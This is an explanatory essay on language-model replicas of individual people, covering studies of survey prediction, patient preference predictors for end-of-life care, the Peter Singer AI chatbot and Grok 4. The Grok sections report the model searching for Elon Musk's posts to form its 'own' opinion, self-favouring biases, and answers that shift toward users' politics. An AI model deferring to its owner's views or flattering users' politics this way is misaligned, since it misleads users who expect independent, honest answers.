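The replicas didn't predict group averages well either. Their average differed from the real one by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues estimate that asking ten people would be roughly as accurate.

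The language model is only partly responsible for the mismatch. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program separately for each outcome, using the same personal data plus the real answers of up to 650 participants. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore seem to contain only limited information about how someone will react to an unfamiliar question, which would limit a better model too.

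### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the replicas differed systematically from the people:

- Insufficient individuation: the replicas were too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: replicas with the full data gave answers closer to those of the demographics-only replicas (an average gap of 0.13 of the scale) than to those of the real people (0.25).
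- Representation bias: replicas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: replicas were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their source persons, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive.
- Hyper-rationality: replicas tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, where the people made mistakes.

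The evidence for the first two is weaker than it looks. A predictor that is unsure about someone should guess close to the average to reduce its likely error, as the replicas that always answered 4 did in the example above, so some narrowing of the range of answers is a sign of sensible prediction. People's answers also contain noise, which adds to their distance from any replica, while two replicas built on the same model share that model's tendencies, which brings their answers closer together.

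Because of this narrowing, a company that tests a product on replicas will still underestimate how many people love or hate it. A replica of an expert is likely to lose her most unusual judgements first, and those may be why someone wanted to copy her.

Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions in their revised study. Replicas given only demographic facts showed most of them. For example, they agreed with a replica that had no personal information 75% of the time, but with their own source person only 61%. Replicas given the interview and survey answers agreed with the replica that had no personal information 64% of the time and with their source person 73%. The gap in accuracy between people with more and less education also shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, and the political lean was close to zero.

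Across eight statistical measures, the richer data removed about half of the typical distortion. The data had no measurable effect on the replicas' hyper-rationality. In the games, their choices were still closer to the ones that earn the most money than the participants' choices were.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives examples of hyper-rationality in well-known tests of human judgement. People's estimates usually move towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. When asked how many African countries there are, three of the models hardly reacted to such a number and gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. In another test, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. For five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the replicas refused.

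A replica that runs on a language model may not copy all of its source person's biases, despite the warning that replicas do. It may drop Irene's errors where the model does not make them itself. That might improve its decisions, but it makes the replica a worse guide to what she would do.

### Why some replicas do much better than others

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got far better results than Peng and colleagues. They built replicas of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades and asks each person hundreds of questions a year. The replicas answered 183 questions the researchers had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. With that correlation, the replicas would correctly show which of two people scored higher about 70% of the time, by the same bell-curve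 calculation as before.

The figures below all compare different people's answers to the same question, although the models and the exact calculations differ.

| Study | What the replicas predicted | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Other questions from the same household survey | up to 0.59 |
| Park and colleagues, GPT-4o with interviews | Personality scores | 0.48 |
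| Zhang and Ma | Tests of reasoning and judgement | mostly below 0.30 |
| Peng and colleagues | New studies on many topics | 0.20 |
| Park and colleagues, GPT-4o with interviews | Choices in economic games | 0.09 |

The most likely explanation is how closely the new questions resembled the material the replicas received. A person's answers about their job and household are good predictors of their other answers on those subjects, but poor predictors of how they will split money with a stranger.

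Two of the studies varied what replicas were told about each person. Park and colleagues built GPT-4o replicas from survey answers. Normalised accuracy was 0.82 when the researchers withheld only the person's answer to the question being asked, and 0.77 when they withheld the answers to every question on the same topic. Zhang and Ma found that replicas predicted personality almost as well from a small set of relevant answers as from everything available, but much worse from demographic facts.

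Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that the design of the data no longer limits this kind of market research. Their results support this for questions similar to ones a company has already asked, but companies usually want replicas to answer questions they have not asked. They found that more data always helped, though the least informative quarter of the questions added little. Replicas also did better with a person's raw answers than with a written summary.

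This suggests that several hundred of Irene's decisions about suppliers could be a reasonable basis for predicting her next one, but would be a poor basis for predicting whom she would lay off.

Replicas may also fail to match how people's answers change over time. Zhang and Ma used a second dataset that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the replicas the date and current news. The models usually identified the events, but their predictions did not consistently improve. A deployer therefore cannot assume that telling Irene's replica about a recession will change its answers the way a recession would change hers.

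### Whether newer models do better

Newer models reproduce people's survey answers more accurately, but probably not because they are better at modelling individuals. Park and colleagues gave interviews with 50 participants to a series of OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

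Across all 1,052 people, replicas built with Claude Opus 5.5 were about 4 points more accurate than those built with the older GPT-4o. Replicas given only demographic facts gained almost as much as those given the interview and survey answers, which suggests that the newer model is not much better at using personal material. Part of the improvement came from consistency. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice only 79% of the time, and after a statistical correction for such noise, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey.

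The newer model was worse on other measures. Given only interviews, it exaggerated the effects of the experiments by a factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o, and its answers were less varied.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the replicas reproduced between 5 (Gemma 4) and 11 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) of 16 human biases, depending on the model, and both of those models are recent.

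The choice of model can change which group results are right. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions, including approval of President Trump and concern about housing costs, on which replicas of its survey respondents came within 5 percentage points of the real results. Both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came that close on some of these questions, but only one of them did on others. Without a real survey to check against, a user would not know which model's result was accurate on which question.

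Training a model on the participants' own answers looks more promising. Park and colleagues did this with a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which removed more of the distortion than Claude Opus 5.5 did. However, this requires real answers to train on, and in the economic games the trained model gave the same answer for nearly every participant.

### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

In an earlier and better-known experiment, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

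A person guessing at random would pick Dennett's own answer over GPT-3's imitations 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to do so about 80% of the time, but the 25 who took part averaged 51%. Ordinary participants did little better than chance. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model would probably fool more of the experts.

The result shows that the model could write passages that experts found plausible as Dennett's, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could predict his views. An expert in this test compares each passage with their own idea of Dennett, and a passage can use his vocabulary and favourite kinds of example while reaching a conclusion he would reject. If the model's four answers to a question contradicted one another, they could not all be his view, but any of them might still fool a reader. An expert might also recognise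 an answer as the model's because of a clumsy phrase, even if Dennett would have agreed with it.

Park and colleagues found evidence that speaking style contributes little to prediction. They replaced each interview with bullet points that kept the facts but removed most of the person's way of speaking, and accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Goldberg's formulas are the extreme case, since they predicted clinicians' ratings without producing any text.

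A stronger test of the Dennett model would have used questions he had never discussed in print and counted how often its conclusions agreed with his. It would also have compared the model with one instructed to answer as a philosopher of his general school, because other philosophers shared many of his views. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now get his answer to a new question.

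## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When a severe stroke or brain injury leaves a patient unable to say what they want, someone else has to decide whether to start or stop treatments such as a ventilator, tube feeding or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Medical facts alone often cannot settle this, because the choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against pain or dependence. Most people leave no written instructions (an advance directive), and those who do may not have foreseen the situation they are in.

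The decision then usually falls to a surrogate, typically a spouse or adult child. In many countries the surrogate should follow "substituted judgement", which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question (what the patient would choose if able to) and a moral claim (that others ought to act on the answer). A replica could help answer the factual question, but its accuracy would not establish the moral claim.

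### How accurate relatives are

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies used 151 hypothetical scenarios in total and compared the treatments patients wanted with those their surrogates predicted. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

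*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance at predicting patients' choices. This description is harsh if chance means a coin toss, but fairer if it means predicting the most common answer for everyone, a method that did well in the survey studies.

Agreement also varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found that it ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. One study in the review, of 50 pairs, linked earlier conversations to better predictions. But *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that such conversations made people more confident about deciding for their partner, and cautions that the conversations may not reduce errors.

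Some of the errors are systematic rather than random. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Similarly, Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own assumptions about quality of life seem to affect what they recommend in cases of dementia.

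### From a population survey to a personal model

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large sample of people about their background, health, values and treatment preferences in various scenarios. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want.

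Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree. A model based on similar people's preferences might find that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, but its prediction would be wrong if her own preferences were unusual. Critics also objected that her age and sex were not the reasons for her preferences.

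Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor, often called the P4, based on a language model. They describe five kinds of input, which a builder could combine:

- the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, together with past treatment decisions from medical records
- answers the patient gave, while still competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments
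- the patient's choices in experiments that force trade-offs, perhaps presented as a game
- answers from relatives and friends about what the patient would want
- a base model already trained on many other people's preferences or records

The builder would first get permission from the patient or, failing that, from the surrogate, and exclude anything the patient had ruled out, such as old posts. The builder would then fine-tune the model on the remaining text. The builder can train the model on medical questionnaires more often than on shopping records, so that the questionnaires influence its answers more.

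Doctors and relatives would then describe the medical situation and ask for a prediction. The proposed output has three parts: which treatment the patient would prefer, how the patient would want others to make the decision (for example, how much say the family should have), and how certain and strong these preferences are. The third may be the hardest to get right, because a language model can word a guess as confidently as a well-supported answer.

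### What the tests measured

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, carried out the first test of a working machine-learning predictor. They trained three statistical models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person wanted CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. None of the models was a replica that could hold a conversation. One used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added richer information about personal preferences.

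All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. But accuracy alone does not distinguish between recommending CPR for someone who did not want it and recommending against it for someone who did. A predictor with 70% accuracy is wrong about 30 of every 100 patients, and a hospital would need to know how many of those errors were of each kind.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model agent with 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore. Participants told the agent which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and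 gave feedback that went into the next prompt.

Participants accepted the agent's recommendation after reading it in 65 of 75 decisions. This is the headline result of 86.7% agreement, and NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, repeats it. The agent matched the choice participants had already made in only 56 decisions (75%). In the other nine decisions where they accepted the recommendation, they had first chosen the opposite.

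Personal information contributed little even to the 75%. Most participants wanted CPR in the first two scenarios but not in the last three. A rule that predicted this for everyone would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, although one can only choose that rule after seeing the answers.

Two other studies raise doubts about whether a language model can learn one person's preferences from a few examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier poster on what appears to be the same work, shows that its 50 cancer patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' choices. In a later poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues attribute such accuracy to data in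 which patients had similar preferences, and say it is unclear whether the models can predict how individuals differ.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier choices produced little or no systematic improvement in their predictions of later ones. A small conventional model fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy when the person had to pick one patient. The examples therefore contained useful information about the person's preferences, but the language models didn't use it effectively. A hospital might predict a patient's choices better with something closer to Goldberg's formulas than with a replica that writes like the patient.

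Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues are more hopeful in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They point to the replicas that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews, and suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is normalised, and the raw accuracy of about 69% is close to the surrogates' 68%, though the questions were too different for a proper comparison.

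As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. It is unclear whether any hospital has started trying a predictor on patients. All the tests above used hypothetical choices, and no deployed system is known to have passed a test against real end-of-life choices.

A real test of these predictions would be hard to design, because the patient cannot confirm the prediction, may die if doctors follow it, and may have changed by the time of any recovery. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict each person's choice from older data, ask the person shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover.

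Hospital records are not an easy substitute. A working group that set out to build a CPR predictor asked in a BMJ blog post whether the tool should predict the instruction in the patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted. The two can differ because a doctor or relative may have influenced the record. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those orders could wrongly predict that a patient wants CPR when the lack of an order reflects that mistrust.

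### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

The main argument for predictors is that people want to control what happens to their bodies, so the best way to respect a patient who can no longer choose is to do what they would have chosen. If a predictor is right more often than a spouse, following it gives more patients the treatment they would have wanted.

Some critics reply that respect also depends on the reasons for a decision. A surrogate who refuses dialysis because the patient hated hospitals is acting on the patient's reason, while a model only finds a pattern in the data. Earp and colleagues consider this a double standard. If a daughter remembers that her father refused a treatment but never learned why, doctors would still take her report seriously.

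They add that a model could at least point to reasons. In their example, it cites an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was. People can then check that the email exists and read it in context. But the example also supports the argument in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If such an email exists, the family can rely on it directly, and if nothing like it exists, the model has little personal evidence to work from. The best reply is that the family may never find one email among 40,000, though that is a clearer reason to build a good search program than to build a replica.

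A different objection is that even an accurate prediction is not a choice. If a waiter correctly predicts that a regular customer will order fish, the customer still has not ordered it. A patient who agreed in advance to the use of a predictor did make a choice, and Earp and colleagues would make its use voluntary for this reason. The predictor's authority then comes from the patient's consent and extends only as far as the patient intended, so someone who wanted it to advise a spouse has not agreed to let it overrule the spouse.

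Patients may also care who decides. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still prioritized family involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong. This weakens the case for leaving everything to relatives, but about a fifth of patients would presumably be unhappy if a more accurate machine replaced their family.

One proposal is for the model to draft an advance directive while the person is still well, which the person would then correct and sign. This largely solves the problem of authority, because the directive would be the person's own choice, but it creates a new risk that the person might defer to the model. In Sim and colleagues' study, participants accepted the agent's answer in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted their own. They may have learned something from its reasons or deferred to a fluent argument, and a signed form would not show which.

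### Preferences that change with illness

A healthy person may be sure that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable and later find it worth living. Nine of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' study changed at least one stated preference during a single workshop, just from reading about new situations, and real illness could easily change more preferences than that.

Earp and colleagues reply that an old directive has the same weakness, and that a model could include messages from the patient's last few weeks. But the updates stop when the patient can no longer communicate, which may be when the greatest changes begin. The model would have to predict how the patient would adapt to an experience they had never had, and none of the tests measured that ability.

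People also disagree about what the model should predict. If a patient always refused injections because of a severe fear of needles, a model of the patient's choices should predict another refusal. Earp and colleagues now prefer to predict what fits the person's deeper values, so that doctors would not withhold a drug because of the phobia. This seems humane, but the available tests don't suit it, because they count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's stated choice. Someone also has to decide which refusals express a value and which express only fear, and that person could override the patient while claiming to follow the patient's true wishes.

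Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) argue in *Substituted Judgment* that the evidence undermines the moral basis of substituted judgement. If they are right, doctors should rely less on substituted judgement, even if a better predictor made it more accurate.

### What families and hospitals stand to gain or lose

Surrogates often find these decisions very distressing, and some feel solely responsible for a relative's death. A prediction based on the patient's own words might reassure them, but it might also displace them as decision-makers. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues expect families to find a numerical answer hard to resist, or to feel obliged to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues respond that use should be optional, that families should receive counselling, and that the surrogate and medical team should remain responsible. They also see a benefit when the prediction and the surrogate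 disagree, because a son might then ask whether he is expressing his father's wishes or his own. They concede that such disagreement could cause more stress, and only a trial with real families could show which effect is larger.

Money could also influence the answer. After reading a scenario from Sim and colleagues that involved a costly move to a nursing home, one participant lowered their ratings for both acceptable pain and acceptable cost from 5 to 1. Not wanting to burden one's family is a genuine preference, but the same person might choose differently if the state paid. A replica that learned only the refusal would repeat it even if the family no longer had to pay.

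The deployer may also have a financial interest. Earp and colleagues list long hospital stays among the burdens that a predictor might reduce. Avoiding a long stay benefits a patient who would not have wanted it, but it also gives a hospital or insurer a reason to prefer a model biased towards predicting that patients would refuse treatment. Publishing separate error rates for wrongly predicted refusals and wrongly predicted acceptances would help to expose this bias. Bonagiri and colleagues would also bar a clinic from reusing a patient's model to classify insurance risk without new consent, justification and review.

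Other critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for them have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. This is a good reason to try something else, but if a predictor is trained on questionnaires, getting people to fill them in would also be difficult.

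### The case against the name "digital twin"

Earp and colleagues compare their proposed system to a "digital psychological twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that no current language model should be called a digital twin. An engineer's digital twin of a turbine constantly receives new measurements, which a patient's "twin" does not. A grieving family might well treat the "twin" as the patient, whereas nobody mistakes the engineer's model for the turbine.

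Annoni and colleagues consider three things the name could mean:

- The system's answers are so similar to the person's that people who know the person cannot tell them apart. Current systems fall short because personal data are patchy, models invent facts, and people change while a trained model stays the same.
- The system draws on the memories and experiences behind the person's identity, and acts as one coherent character at work, at home and elsewhere. Text records only a small part of a life, and a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as predicting a man's love of photography from his age group rather than his trips to Venice.
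- The system has experiences like the person's. Annoni and colleagues consider today's models almost certainly not conscious.

Their evidence on the first meaning is weaker than they suggest. They say the experts in the Dennett experiment could reliably identify the philosopher, but those experts picked the right answer only about half the time. More importantly, a predictor does not need to sound like the person, and the Swiss models produced no text. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the name than to the tool.

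The name could still do harm. Annoni and colleagues fear that it encourages developers to copy a patient's voice and mannerisms, and that relatives may then defer to the imitation even when they have information it lacks. Nobody has tested this on surrogates. The closest evidence Annoni and colleagues offer is an experiment in which people favoured social reform after reading about crime described as a "virus", and tougher enforcement after reading about it described as a "predator". Annoni and colleagues suggest "role-playing system" or "linguistic pattern engine" instead, but want researchers to study how users react to such labels. A hospital could avoid much of the danger by presenting the result as a probability, alongside the messages that support it, and never in the patient's voice.

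### One patient and three answers

Karl, an invented 74-year-old, cannot communicate after a severe stroke and now has pneumonia. He will probably die within days without a ventilator. His doctors estimate a one-in-three chance that he will talk with his family again if he is put on one, though he would need care for the rest of his life.

Eleven years ago Karl signed a directive refusing "machines to keep me alive". His wife, Helen, is sure he would now accept the ventilator, because he told her last year that he would put up with a lot to see their granddaughter grow up. A replica of Karl, built with his consent from his emails and medical records, gives a 70% probability that he would refuse it.

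If the replica makes the decision, the doctors withhold the ventilator and Karl dies, and nobody will find out if the prediction was wrong. Helen's conversation with him does not affect the decision, because it is not in the data.

If the replica is evidence, the doctors first have to ask how much its answer should change their minds. Suppose that such replicas are right 70% of the time and spouses 68%, whichever answer is correct, and that their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, the odds that Karl would refuse are

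(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.32 / 0.68) ≈ 1.1

which is a probability of about 52%. The replica and Helen almost cancel out. If they had both predicted a refusal, the probability would have been about 83%.

The doctors then ask what the 70% is based on. The replica's output cites the directive and several emails from the same year, when Karl's brother was dying on a ventilator. Treating the directive and the replica as separate evidence would therefore count one old opinion twice. When the builder removes the directive and those emails, the prediction falls to 50%, so the replica provides no information about Karl's more recent wishes.

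Helen's account needs checking too, since her wish to keep him alive could affect her memory. Their daughter remembers the same conversation. The directive does not make clear whether Karl meant to refuse a few days on a ventilator or only permanent dependence on one. In a country where directives bind doctors, a clear refusal would have decided whether to ventilate him before anyone consulted the replica.

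Helen and the doctors agree to try the ventilator for ten days and then decide again, partly because they can stop the treatment later but could not undo Karl's death. They record their reasons and take responsibility for the decision. The replica could have changed their decision by finding a message from last month in which Karl told a friend he would not want treatment after another stroke. Helen might never have seen such a message, and it would deserve far more weight than the replica's 70% prediction.

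## Chatbots that give one person's moral or political views: Peter Singer AI and Grok

Karl's wife and doctors knew whose choice the replica was predicting, and they could check its answer against other evidence. Someone who asks a public chatbot a moral or political question may not know that the answer reflects one person's views. Peter Singer AI is named after the philosopher it imitates. Grok, a general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is not presented as representing anyone, but in July 2025 users saw it looking up Musk's opinions before answering.

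### How Sankalpa Ghose built Peter Singer AI

Singer is a utilitarian, meaning he judges actions by their effects on well-being. He is best known for his arguments about animals and global poverty. At a conference in Princeton in October 2023, Sankalpa Ghose of Alethic Research handed Singer a phone running a simple chatbot version of him. Singer asked it about the suffering of wild animals and seemed to recognise his own view in the reply.

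*Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer) describes how the public version of Peter Singer AI was built. Singer supplied his writings, and colleagues collected interview transcripts and information about his events. The system retrieves passages from this material when it answers, and Ghose's prompts set its character, main topics and safety limits. It opened to the public in autumn 2024. *Is that what I think like?* (Ghose, 2025) reports that by January 2025 it had exchanged more than 80,000 messages with users in 100 countries.

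Singer told the IDB, a development bank for Latin America, that he gets a constant flow of emails asking for his views, and that the chatbot lets him reach more of these people. When he corrected drafts of its answers, he found them accurate but less direct than his own writing, and objected to the word "delves", which he said he never uses. Ghose then changed the chatbot's instructions. Yet the launch post under Singer's name, *Introducing Peter Singer AI*, invites readers to "delve into topics such as animal rights". Singer may not have written all of it, so readers can't always tell whose words they are reading, even when the person has approved the replica.

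### Where the chatbot and Singer disagree

Most of what Singer has said about its accuracy concerns one conversation. In December 2024 the philosopher Matti Häyry, who knows Singer, asked the chatbot whether scientists should stop experimenting on *C. elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long that might be able to feel pain. Häyry then asked Singer about the answers. Singer found nothing "really wrong", but he would have answered differently in several places:

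- He would have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons probably cannot feel pain.
- The chatbot appealed to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. Singer thinks utilitarians should not treat this as an independent principle.
- Häyry suggested that if we may not expose people to disgusting smells, we should not do it to worms. Singer would have disputed the claim about people, but the chatbot let it pass.
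- Singer would have argued against Häyry's negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. The chatbot called Häyry's perspective thoughtful.

Ghose had deliberately made the chatbot mild by instructing it to be friendly at all times. He also worried that users could provoke a more combative version into statements Singer would never make. In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) agrees that this was the right initial choice. But the mildness can also obscure which arguments Singer rejects, and a reader of this conversation could easily conclude that he accepts some of them.

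The IDB put the same questions to Singer and the chatbot and found their answers closely aligned, though Singer said his replica might be "a bit more cautious" than he is. But Warburton, in *Everyday Philosophy*, complains that the chatbot's tone is hectoring and evangelical. As with the Dennett experiment, nobody seems to have counted how often the chatbot reaches Singer's conclusions on questions he has not discussed in print, although someone still could because Singer is alive.

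On questions Singer has not written about, retrieval can only supply passages on related subjects, and the language model has to fill the gap from its general training. The chatbot's appeal to precaution may be an example, although Häyry's question had mentioned precaution. Ghose and colleagues describe no rule that makes the chatbot decline such questions. The Prindle Institute (2025) found its answers reasonable on philosophy that Singer has written about, but its knowledge less robust than ChatGPT's. Citations would help readers notice when Singer has written nothing relevant. LuFlot, a chatbot based on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work, includes citations in its answers, according to the Blog of the APA's *LuFlot* (2024).

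Changes of mind are a different problem, because the library can contain both the old view and the new one. For decades Singer held that we should satisfy preferences, but he later thought that we should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. The chatbot gave the later view when Häyry asked, but a search could also return a passage from one of the older books.

In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) asks who is right if Singer's published work supports more caution about worms than Singer does. Singer answers that he can say his earlier writings were mistaken and explain why, though only while he is alive, and that readers may still prefer the chatbot's answer.

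### What users saw Grok 4 do

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. While it works on an answer, it displays its searches and a summary of its reasoning. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", with a request for one word. The display showed a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

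The news agency AFP ran its own tests for *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). When AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok said that one candidate's $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

The behaviour was inconsistent, however. Musk did not come up in most of AFP's tests. When another user asked the Israel question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

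Grok's system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation to instruct the model, did not mention Musk. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, it had written in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching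 for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

### Side effect, deliberate steering or shared training data

The evidence suggests that the searches were a side effect of the model's information about its owner. An instruction to copy Musk would not explain why Grok sometimes searched for its own past statements, or why the word "you" in the question made so much difference. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one reasoning display in which the stated reason for considering Musk's view was "built by xAI". But outsiders cannot inspect Grok's training, so they cannot rule out that xAI rewarded agreement with Musk during it.

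Experiments on other models make the side effect more plausible. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to assign good and bad words to "GPT" or "Gemini". When told nothing about its identity, it favoured GPT in 53% of its choices, which is close to chance. Adding one line telling it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, and a line telling it that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%. Models also favoured their own companies and chief executives, though favouring an executive is not the same as adopting that person's opinion on Gaza.

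The side effect also seems to have persisted in a milder form after the July fix. In The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, a reporter asked 20 models to choose a favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. Nearly all chose Gandhi, but the later Grok 4.1 Fast chose Musk in all ten runs and cited his role in creating it.

But xAI also steered Grok's politics on purpose. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok answered misinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

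The New York Times tested this more widely by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Evidently, a blunt instruction such as "be politically incorrect" does not reproduce one man's opinions very precisely.

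In the same tests, a business version of Grok without the public prompt gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Similar training text probably explains much of that resemblance, but it cannot explain the searches for Musk's posts or the answers that changed when only the prompt did.

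### Tests of Grok in 2026

Later tests mostly measured whether Grok leaned left or right, which is a poor substitute for comparing its answers with Musk's. Their results also depend heavily on the method. According to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, in June 2026 the Washington Post classed 40% of Grok's answers as left-leaning and 33% as right-leaning. For ChatGPT the figures were 80% and 3%.

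Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, varied the user instead. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. Scores ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position, its answers reached 9.2 with strongly liberal users and fell to 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users, scoring 0.83 with the most conservative, but its answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions usually declined to take a position, so counting refusals as neutral hides this change by giving similar averages of 5.10 and 4.72.

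Timoneda notes that the shift fits Musk's public statements but that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended it. A faithful replica of Musk would not show this shift, because it would give liberals and conservatives the same opinion.

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

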